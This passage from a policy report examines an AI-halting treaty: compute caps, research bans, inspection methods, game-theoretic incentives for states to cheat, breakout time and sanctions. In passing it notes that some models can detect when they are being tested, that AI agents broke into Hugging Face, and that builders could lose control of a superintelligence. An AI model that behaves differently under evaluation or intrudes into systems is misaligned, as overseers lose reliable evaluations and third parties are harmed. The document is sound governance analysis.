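| 6x | Inside Epoch AI's range | $2.2 \times 10^{26}$ | 1.7 years |
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess | $10^{27}$ | 1.3 years |
| 60x | MIRI's high estimate | $2.2 \times 10^{29}$ | 9 months |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI thinks that better training data, rather than better algorithms, may explain most of the gains. One source of such data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the training compute. Under MIRI's draft, existing large models would stay in service, so developers could use them as teachers for new models that comply with the cap. But the teachers would no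 longer improve, so the gains from distillation should eventually diminish.

### Would a treaty slow the gains?

Defenders of a cap can reply that the fast gains of the past came while developers were using ever more compute, and that a treaty would end those conditions. The best evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from small models, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same score. Together, the components they tested made the models less than ten times as efficient.

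They then trained transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 6 times at $10^{15}$ FLOP to 26 times at $3 \times 10^{16}$, according to Epoch AI. Two changes of this kind, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, accounted for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. If they are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from a few old ones that helped more as training runs became larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that developers who are short of compute have little reason to look for methods that work only at a larger scale, and no way to test them.

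But the experiments used at most $10^{18}$ FLOP, and the conclusions about frontier models rely on extrapolating from there to $10^{23}$ FLOP. Under a cap, developers would also keep the gains they have already made at the permitted scale.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), however, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. DeepSeek-V3's training also supports this conclusion. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) recounts that DeepSeek, which complained of American chip restrictions, reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train the model, while a Llama model that performed no better took 30.8 million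 on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure.

A ban on research would probably slow progress more than a cap does. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, and calls the figure speculative. In a standard model of innovation, the pace of progress is proportional to $R^{\lambda}$, where $R$ is research effort and $\lambda$ is at most 1, and lower the more researchers duplicate each other's work. If effort fell to 10% and $\lambda$ were 1, efficiency gains would take 27 years instead of 2.7 to make a training run under the cap equivalent to one with GPT-4's compute. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, they would take about nine years. Either delay would be valuable. The evidence supports the claim that a treaty could slow efficiency gains, but most of the delay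 in this calculation depends on people obeying the research ban.

### Getting more from existing models

A developer can improve a model's answers without training it further by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and a correct answer is easy to recognise, 20 independent attempts succeed with probability

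$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

Running a trained model doesn't count towards a training cap, and it is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, it estimated that better algorithms contributed a gain of about 3x a year. If that continued for three years, 16 H100s could do inference work that takes about 430 today.

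Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that dangerous amounts of inference might still require large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. That would help for a while, but efficiency gains shrink the cluster needed.

Anyone can also retrain a model whose weights are public. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, and fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For DeepSeek-V3, 1% would be about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in under two months. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's sets a FLOP limit on further training, and this example would fall below it.

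Governments could not solve the problem by ordering everyone to delete a dangerous model. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves intermediate versions, so Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, even for a model that its developer never released. Once someone had trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor inference even on clusters too small to require registration under the treaty.

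### Training spread over many small sites

The registration limits in MIRI's draft work only if nobody joins unregistered clusters together. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would have 1,600 chips, enough to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 18 days if communication between sites caused no delay. In practice, the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data from other sites. Researchers are working on methods that need less communication, and Barnett reports that both frontier companies and smaller groups were still publishing them in 2026. He gives no figures for how large or efficient such runs have become, so the size of this threat is harder to estimate than that of the others.

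An undeclared network of this kind would be illegal under MIRI's draft, but inspectors would still have to detect the connection. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, lowering the registration limit, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. A lower registration limit would mean more searches of private premises, and a competent violator might disguise the traffic. The draft's limits on research into distributed training could keep the methods from improving, but people would still know the ones already published.

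### When AI systems do the research

The research ban becomes much harder to enforce once AI systems can do the research. These systems have already changed the work of the people who build them. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days by mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. This measures how much code people finish with AI's help, and is weak evidence about whether AI can choose a good research question.

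*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. In the model, this requires both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it gets out of each chip to grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Automating more tasks without improving efficiency spreads the same chips over more work, while improving efficiency alone leaves research limited by the tasks that still need humans.

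Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 that continued acceleration requires. When the inputs varied across the range of published evidence, acceleration sustained itself in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% figure as a probability. The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, which a hidden project would be short of.

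The treaty could run into trouble even without a runaway acceleration. Scher points out that most AI research currently takes both human experts and compute, but a project with sufficiently capable AI would need only compute and would not have to recruit well-known scientists.

Inspectors would then have to monitor what people ask AI models to do. On declared chips, software could scan requests and answers for forbidden research, or the chips could run only approved models. Many companies already scan for other prohibited uses. The difficult part would be proving to a rival government that the scan covers everything and that nobody can trick it. Scher says close surveillance of AI systems has the advantage of raising fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people. But neither scanning nor restricting chips to approved models covers a hidden cluster. The parties to a treaty signed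 now would also have to decide which existing models are already too useful for AI research.

### Telling banned research from controlled research

MIRI's draft lists the kinds of research it restricts but gives no test for deciding which are banned and which are merely controlled. A Research Controls division, in which every party has a representative, would classify each activity and could move the boundary later, including at a researcher's request. The online version, *Article VIII*, uses the same procedure for its longer list.

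Suppose a hospital team invents a better way to train a model that reads X-rays. Medical applications are permitted, but the method becomes restricted research if it would also make general-purpose models much cheaper to train. The division could classify it as controlled, which would let the team continue under monitoring, or ban it. The draft provides a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries like this one. But the team might have to run an illegal experiment to find out whether its method works on general-purpose models.

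Letting officials decide the boundary between controlled and banned research allows the rules to keep up with the science. But a government could then accuse another of banned research that seemed only controlled when it began. A public record of rulings would help, though violators might learn from detailed rulings which ideas are worth pursuing.

### How inspectors would check

Under Article IX of the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work on something close to it. A researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Officials would also track where these people work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI developers. The US nuclear regulator has used a similar arrangement since 1978, keeping resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant.

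Scher's catalogue of 28 possible measures also includes several that depend on software. An AI model could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only apparent violations to inspectors, which would keep most commercial secrets private. The inspectors would need assurance that the company had submitted all its code and had not manipulated the reviewing model. Companies could also register research plans in advance, which would mainly catch accidental violations.

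One of the more promising measures is to review the code of every training run on monitored chips for methods that nobody has published or declared. A secret team can test an idea on a few chips, but it may need a large cluster to train a powerful model, and an unfamiliar algorithm in the code run there would expose the team. This check fails if the team has enough hidden chips for the final training. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements. Such tests can justify an investigation but prove little, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from what went into it, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

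### Why a small team is hard to find

Satellites can find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue would have needed no more than eight. Eight H100s use only about as much power as eight homes, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. Many of the innovations also took no more than about $10^{21}$ FLOP, a tenth of the amount at which MIRI's draft requires permission for a training run.

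AI researchers are easier to watch than chips, at least for now. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and that the group critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. Foreign intelligence services would have a fair chance of noticing if twenty well-known researchers took vaguely described government jobs in the same city. They would be less likely to notice if the researchers were not yet known. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

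Interviews also produce many false alarms when violators are rare. Imagine that officials interview 5,000 researchers, of whom 20 work on a secret project, and that the interviewers correctly suspect 80% of the liars and wrongly suspect 10% of the honest. They would end up with

$$0.8 \times 20 = 16 \quad \text{guilty suspects and} \quad 0.1 \times 4{,}980 = 498 \quad \text{innocent ones}.$$

Only about 3% of the suspects would be guilty. The numbers are invented, but polygraphs are not known to be reliable enough to do much better. Interviews would be most useful for deciding whom to investigate further, alongside financial records, intercepted messages and whistleblower reports.

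Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points in a talk on an earlier draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). He described the list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach" and said he was not sure it would work. In the 2026 catalogue he is still uncertain, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

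### Earlier restrictions on research

Governments have restricted research before, most thoroughly in nuclear physics. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out, although courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The law controls who may share this information while government laboratories continue to develop it, whereas an AI treaty would have to stop governments as well. The United States used export rules to hold back private work on cryptography until 1996, which is a closer comparison to AI because cryptography is software with many civilian uses.

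The Biological Weapons Convention bans governments from developing biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors. Members can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but none has ever done so. A right to inspect is of limited use against a small AI laboratory if nobody knows where to look, or if governments hesitate to accuse each other.

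Voluntary restraint has worked best where scientists themselves saw the danger. At Asilomar, for example, biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain experiments with recombinant DNA. In 2014 the US government paused its funding for research that could make some viruses more dangerous, but the pause did not prohibit privately funded work. AI companies have plenty of private money, so withdrawing public grants would do little to stop them.

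Paying researchers to do other work may be more promising. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills to countries that wanted a bomb. A similar programme for AI would have to compete with the industry's salaries, but the group of researchers who matter most is small, and many of them would probably prefer a legal job to a secret one.

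Nuclear restrictions could also rely on control of materials. A scientist who learned how to design a bomb still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and which governments guard. Better training algorithms, by contrast, reduce the number of chips needed, so a failure of the research ban would also weaken the controls on chips.

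## Why a state might cheat on a treaty it wants

A government can want an AI treaty and still have a reason to break it. It benefits when other governments comply, and it might benefit even more by secretly continuing restricted work while they do. Inspectors will miss some violations, especially those that involve hidden chips or small research teams. Whether a government complies anyway depends on what it expects to gain from an undetected violation and what it expects to lose if caught.

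### Two versions of the race

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the problem as a game between two countries. Each country develops artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks) either at a normal pace or at a faster pace that neglects safety. The country that finishes first receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, $x$. If either accelerates, both lose $c$ because of the added risk of accidents, misuse and war.

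The model is about speed rather than treaties, but the normal pace can stand for compliance and the faster pace for cheating. Suppose that $A = 10$, $B = 2$, $x = 20\%$ and $c = 1$. These values are invented. Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

| Low risk ($c = 1$) | Country 2 complies | Country 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 complies | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 |
| Country 1 cheats | 7.4, 2.6 | 5, 5 |

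This is a prisoner's dilemma. Country 1 does better by cheating whether Country 2 complies (7.4 instead of 6) or cheats (5 instead of 2.6), and the same is true for Country 2. Both therefore cheat and get 5 each, although each would have got 6 if both had complied.

If the race is more dangerous and $c$ rises to 4, the payoffs become:

| High risk ($c = 4$) | Country 2 complies | Country 2 cheats |
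|---|---|---|
| Country 1 complies | 6, 6 | −0.4, 4.4 |
| Country 1 cheats | 4.4, −0.4 | 2, 2 |

In what game theorists call a stag hunt, a country does best by complying if its rival complies and by cheating if its rival cheats. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

The game changes from one to the other when $c$ exceeds the expected benefit of a head start:

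$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) = 0.3 \times 8 = 2.4.$$

Leaders who expect the winner to control the AI it builds will put $c$ below this level and see a prisoner's dilemma, while those who expect the winner to lose control will put $c$ above it and see a stag hunt. If losing control would do each country 20 units of harm on the same scale, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when leaders put the chance of losing control at 12%.

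### Fear as a reason to cheat

In a stag hunt, neither country wants to cheat first, but each may cheat because it thinks the other will. Let $p$ be the probability that the other side complies. With the numbers above, compliance pays if

$$p \geq \frac{2.4}{c}.$$

A government has to be at least 60% confident in its rival at $c = 4$, but only 24% confident at $c = 10$. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also concludes, without these numbers, that the more dangerous leaders think the race is, the less reliable verification has to be. If $c$ is below 2.4, however, the required confidence exceeds 100%, so trust alone can't prevent cheating.

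Even a government that is not trying to win a race for advanced AI could break the treaty because of a false rumour that a rival was cheating. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) gives an example of restraint that ended by accident. Britain and Germany began the Second World War by avoiding attacks on each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then launched the Blitz. A company that exceeded an AI treaty's FLOP limit by mistake could set off a similar sequence. A channel for communicating about incidents and a low rate of false alarms would help to prevent this.

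### Which game leaders think they are playing

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the assumption behind most arguments for racing, that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons. If that is true, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. An AI that can overpower a foreign army could also destroy the country that built it if that country lost control of it. Even if the country kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have enough power to overthrow their own democracy. A government that cares mainly about its survival should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

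Their own example shows how this can fail. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build. A treaty could change that decision by lowering the chance that China builds one to below 10%. But an American president who puts the risk of losing control at only 1% would need to be 99% sure that China was complying before holding back.

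There is little direct evidence of what leaders believe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. It is a preprint with two co-authors from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper cites opinion polls, statements by scientists, new AI safety institutes and Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and polls of the public are weak evidence of what presidents think. Bessent's view that America's lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models fits the first table better than the second.

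For cooperation to work, both governments have to see a stag hunt, and each has to know that the other does. If China saw a prisoner's dilemma, it would cheat, and the United States would cheat in response even if it feared the race. Abraham and colleagues therefore think that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the risks as well as verification. Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

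### How likely detection has to be

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a government may comply if it expects to be caught. Let $G$ be its gain from undetected cheating and $L$ its loss if the other side detects the violation in time, both measured against compliance. If $D$ is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth

$$(1 - D)G - DL$$

on average. Compliance pays when this is zero or less, which means

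$$D \geq \frac{G}{G + L}.$$

If a government would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from failure, $D$ has to be at least 90%. The stakes are much less extreme in Gan's (2026) *Agreements Have a Clock*, where a country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1.0 from an open race. That makes $G = 0.7$ and $L = 1.5$, so a 32% chance of detection is enough. Gan calls his numbers illustrative and says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to strategic control.

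Relying on such a low $D$ for deterrence is also risky, because a government that miscalculated and cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A treaty meant to prevent human extinction should probably aim for a higher chance of detection than deterrence alone requires.

Part of $L$ is the loss of future cooperation. Abraham and colleagues model this with a repeated game in which the countries choose again each round until one of them reaches AGI, and a single violation leads to a permanent race. Suppose each country earns 1 per round from ordinary AI if both comply, 0.5 if both race, and 1.5 if it alone cheats. With the payoffs in the first table, complying is the better choice if the chance of reaching AGI is 10% per round, because the countries have many rounds of cooperation to lose. At 50% per round, cheating is the better choice. The temptation to cheat may therefore be greatest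 when AGI seems close, which is also when a violation would be most dangerous.

### Breakout time

Inspectors get more chances to notice a violation the longer it lasts. If they have a chance $m$ of detecting it each month, and the months are independent, the chance of detection over $T$ months is

$$D = 1 - (1 - m)^T.$$

For a government that gains nine times as much as it risks, the results are:

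| Chance of detection per month | Length of the secret effort | Total chance of detection | Does it reach 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 months | 72% | No |
| 20% | 12 months | 93% | Yes |
| 20% | 3 months | 49% | No |

Inspectors with a 20% chance of detecting a violation each month would meet the 90% target against a year-long effort but miss it against a three-month one. Breakout time, the time a violator needs to get from its first breach to the forbidden capability, therefore matters as much as the quality of inspections. To reach 90% within three months, inspectors would need a 54% chance of detection every month. The other side also needs time to respond. If that takes two months, inspectors must detect a year-long effort within its first ten months, and their chance of doing so falls from 93% to 89%, just short of the target.

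A low compute cap can lengthen breakout time, even if inspectors can't enforce it perfectly. Suppose a dangerous model needs $10^{27}$ FLOP and the cap is $10^{24}$. A secret site with 1,000 H100s would exceed the cap within a month but would need about 80 years to produce the dangerous model. A site with 100,000 H100s would need 290 days. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the larger site would need only 11 days, so a fixed cap would provide less breakout time each year.

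A government could also break out openly, by expelling the inspectors and using its declared data centres for training. Everyone would know at once, but a million H100s could perform $10^{27}$ FLOP in 29 days. Chips that the treaty leaves running for permitted work shorten breakout time, however well inspectors monitor them. Turning off or dismantling some of these chips would lengthen that time.

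Gan shows how a pause could become harder to maintain even if nobody cheats. In his model, companies keep adding chips during the pause, and compute doubles every six months. A follower six months behind the leader would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it started cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 if it started after two. Inspectors have to work harder as this time shrinks, and eventually monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperation, which happens after about 19 months in Gan's example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to nearly 32 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start.

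These dates matter only if a follower gains something important by overtaking a paused leader. In Gan's simulation, the leader restarts after three years and still reaches the most advanced level first. A temporary lead matters in his model only if the follower can use it before then, for example to attack. Limits on chip production would also push the dates back, though better algorithms would let the follower keep advancing.

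How quickly a country can respond to cheating depends partly on the treaty's design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares treaties that only monitor chips with treaties that build restrictions into the chips. Under monitoring, a country can resume its own development as soon as it detects a violation. With built-in restrictions, it must first work out how to unlock its chips, so a rival that has already secretly learned to do this gets a head start.

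### The case against signing

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the United States should not accept binding limits because it leads in AI, gets the largest share of the economic and military benefits, and so would give up more than any other country. Its rivals, they argue, would use a pause to catch up or overtake it. They write that when their security or prosperity is at stake, states "cheat and fail to live up to their legal commitments", and that safety agreements will never bind illiberal governments. They also doubt that anyone could check compliance, because inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code that companies and governments would refuse to give.

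Part of this argument applies only to a country that stops alone. In Gan's model, a follower takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that halts alone, but the gap stays the same if both comply. McBride and Thierer would answer that China would not comply, so the dispute again depends on how likely cheating is to be detected. Their objection about access is stronger against a treaty that audits models or restricts research than against a simple cap on compute.

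Some historical evidence supports the claim that states cheat. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow concluded that unilateral restraint is rare, but also that reciprocity was the key to compliance, so states do hold back when they expect the other side to respond in kind. Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the 1925 ban on poison gas in war only on condition that it would stop binding them if another country broke it. Lamberth and Scharre also find that an agreement's legal status makes little difference to its success.

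Arms control works best for weapons that are not very useful, which should worry supporters of an AI treaty more than the general record of cheating. Most states have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers keep their far more destructive arsenals because these are politically valuable. Controllable superintelligence would be more valuable than either. The closest encouraging precedent is that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit certain nuclear weapons without giving them up. Those treaties needed only two parties and applied in peacetime, as would an agreement between the United States and China.

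Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous the race is. McBride and Thierer consider fears of new AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction overblown, which in the payoff tables means a small $c$. If $c$ is small, they are right that a treaty offers the United States little. They wrote in January 2025, well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, but that incident did not settle whether more capable systems would be controllable.

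### The leader, the follower and states outside

The model of Roussel and colleagues allows one country to be ahead. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the cost of losing control, $C$, against it. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. If the winner takes everything and the countries have a fairly good idea of who is ahead, their formulas give these outcomes:

| Outcome | Evenly matched countries | Leader with an 88% chance of winning if both race |
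|---|---|---|
| Both race | $C$ below 1.6 | $C$ below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | Does not occur | $C$ from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | $C$ from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Both pause | $C$ above 8.9 | $C$ above 3.6 |

When one country is clearly ahead, the follower needs a greater fear of disaster before it will stop. It expects to lose if both countries race carefully, so it has more to gain from neglecting safety. The leader risks less by being careful, though the model probably understates that risk. In the model, a paused leader still wins 62% of the time against a racing follower, because a pause slows a country's progress without stopping it. Under a treaty that forbids frontier training altogether, a leader that complied while its rival cheated would be in a much worse position.

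A follower that signs accepts second place for as long as the halt lasts, but the leader stops pulling away. The follower also gives up less progress than it might seem, because much of that progress depends on the leader. In Gan's model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source shrinks as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped. Gan derives the figure from assumed catch-up times, not measurements. The leader has a different reason to cheat. It already has better researchers and more chips, so a secret programme might give it a decisive advantage before the follower could respond.

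Most other countries could not build superintelligence soon, so they have little to gain from a secret project. They might still earn money by hosting one for a foreign company or government. A country outside the treaty gets the safety benefits of everyone else's restraint without accepting inspections, and it loses only what the members deny it, such as access to chips. Lamberth and Scharre note that arms control becomes harder as the number of necessary parties grows. A treaty could start with only the United States and China, but over time more countries would become able to threaten it.

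### When China makes its own chips

China still needs foreign chips and chipmaking machines, so it would lose a great deal if it were cut off from them for a violation. Once it can produce enough advanced chips itself, that part of $L$ disappears. If $L$ started equal to $G$ and then fell to a ninth of $G$, the required chance of detection would rise from 50% to 90%. Detection would also become harder at about the same time, because foreign sales records would no longer cover China's new chips.

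China could also break out faster. Gan calculates that a follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. With his other numbers unchanged, the agreement would not be worthwhile even on the first day, because it needs a response window of at least 6.9 months.

On the other hand, the United States would give up less by signing if its lead were smaller. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched countries can sustain a mutual pause when $C$ is only 1.6, provided they trust each other, compared with 3.6 when one is clearly ahead. Together, the two models suggest that both sides would be more willing to sign, but harder to police, if China were more nearly equal to the United States. American export controls may keep China dependent for a few years, but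 they also give China a reason to build an industry that would end that dependence.

### Making compliance worth more

A treaty can reduce the temptation to cheat by giving the losing side a share of the winnings. In the first payoff table, the winner gets 10 and the other country 2. If the countries agreed to share the benefits of AI so that the second country received 7, the expected benefit of a head start would fall from 2.4 to

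$$0.3 \times (10 - 7) = 0.9.$$

That is less than the cost of 1, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt even though the danger stayed the same. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share after it had won. A country with a decisive military advantage could refuse, and its rival knows this in advance. The promise is more believable if sharing starts early, for example with medical tools from existing models, or if the countries pool their compute.

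Access to chips is easier to deliver, and MIRI's draft already offers it to members. If China received them in yearly instalments, it would lose the next delivery if it violated the treaty. Suppose this raised $L$ until $G$ was only twice $L$. The required chance of detection would fall from 90% to 67%, and inspectors with a 10% chance of detecting a violation each month would be enough against a 12-month effort. But the chips would also shorten breakout time, because a government that left the treaty could use all the chips it had received. The parties could limit this by placing the chips in monitored facilities with slow links between groups, or by renting out computing time from data centres in a third country. Neither arrangement would appeal much to a Chinese government that wants to stop depending on foreign technology.

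Shared safety research has fewer drawbacks. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation lasts about 19 months. A verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends this to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less attractive. The parties would have to choose carefully what to share, since work on making models more controllable can also make them more useful.

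## Responding to violations, and leaving the treaty

Detecting a violation helps only if the other parties can agree on what they have seen and act before the violator has finished. Governments have usually taken years to do this in nuclear disputes, but a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's proposed ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP in 29 days.

### From suspicion to inspection

Suppose American intelligence notices a warehouse in western China with far more cooling equipment than a warehouse needs. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States would notify China, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. If the explanation were unconvincing, the United States could ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the council agreed, China would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials could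 watch the building and search anyone who left. Both countries would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

Inspectors could therefore be inside after about six days, when 1,000 chips would have completed only a fifth of the forbidden run. But the draft sets no deadline for the council's decision, and China, as a council member, could withhold its consent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based this procedure, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. With two council members, the same rule would let either country insist on an inspection of the other. The yearly limit would give some protection against using inspections to harass or spy.

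The draft requires "credible information" for an inspection but does not define the term or make the accuser reveal its sources. According to Baker, nuclear inspectors similarly receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and then investigate the suspect site themselves. In February 1993, for example, American satellite images helped to persuade the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to demand access to two suspected waste sites in North Korea. Ten years later, the United States showed the UN Security Council intercepted conversations and satellite images as evidence of Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist.

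A rival that has seen only a summary of the evidence has good reason to doubt it, but full disclosure would show a violator what to hide next time. An accuser that suspects a data centre can often avoid this problem by naming the location and letting inspectors collect the evidence, though a secret research team may have no single location to inspect.

Even after an inspection, the council would have to decide whether the evidence proved a violation, and China could again block the decision. The American-Soviet treaties had no judge to rule on violations either. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Soviet government claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space and admitted the violation only in 1989. The treaty survived because an unfinished radar did not threaten anyone immediately.

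### How long the nuclear cases took

The table shows how long steps in the Iranian and North Korean cases took and how much computation 1,000 hidden H100 chips could do in the same time, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Step | Time | Work by 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Iran: from the exposure of the Natanz enrichment site to the first inspection there (August 2002 to February 2003) | 6 months | $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
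| Iran: from that inspection to the IAEA board's finding of non-compliance (September 2005) | 31 months | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Iran: from the finding to the first UN sanctions (December 2006) | 15 months | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| North Korea: from the demand for a special inspection to a deal that froze its reactors (February 1993 to October 1994) | 20 months | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
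| North Korea: from its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty to UN sanctions after its first nuclear test (January 2003 to October 2006) | 45 months | $4.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Iran deal of 2015: the longest wait it allowed for access to a suspected site | 24 days | $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP |

In the Iranian case, 52 months passed between exposure and sanctions. In that time, the hidden chips could have done more than twice the computation estimated to have been used to train GPT-4. The 24-day limit in the Iran deal is the only interval in the table that is short enough, by a narrow margin, to interrupt a training run at MIRI's ceiling.

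Some of the delay was deliberate, because European governments were negotiating with Iran, and Iran suspended enrichment for part of the period. Governments can act much faster when they agree that they must. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. But nobody disputed that Iraqi troops were in Kuwait, whereas a suspected training run would usually be open to dispute.

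### Withholding chips and trade

A coalition could respond first by suspending a violator's access to shared computing centres, AI services and new chips. These measures are easy to reverse, so governments could take them on weaker evidence than they would need for an attack. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a country cut off by the United States, China and their close allies could not replace its chips as they wore out. Coalition members could also refuse to import the violator's AI services.

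Cutting off a country's chip supply would hurt it over several years, but would not stop a training run on chips it already had. This works best against small countries. Cutting off the United States would require Taiwan and the Netherlands to act against a country that helps protect them. China can retaliate, as it did in April 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs.

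Broader sanctions have a mixed record. The MIRI Technical Governance Team treats North Korea as a good example of how the world can deal with a country that seeks dangerous technology. Scher and colleagues, from the same team, concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Sanctions probably did more to bring Iran to the 2015 deal, which lifted most of them in return for limits on its nuclear programme. The deal came almost nine years after the first UN sanctions.

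The Security Council cannot impose sanctions on the United States or China without the target's consent, since both have a veto. The General Assembly can only recommend sanctions. The Iran nuclear deal included a way around the veto. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could use the same mechanism, but some countries might still refuse to recognise the sanctions. Countries could instead promise in advance to impose their own sanctions without waiting for the UN, though few would find it easy to keep that promise if the violator were their largest trading partner.

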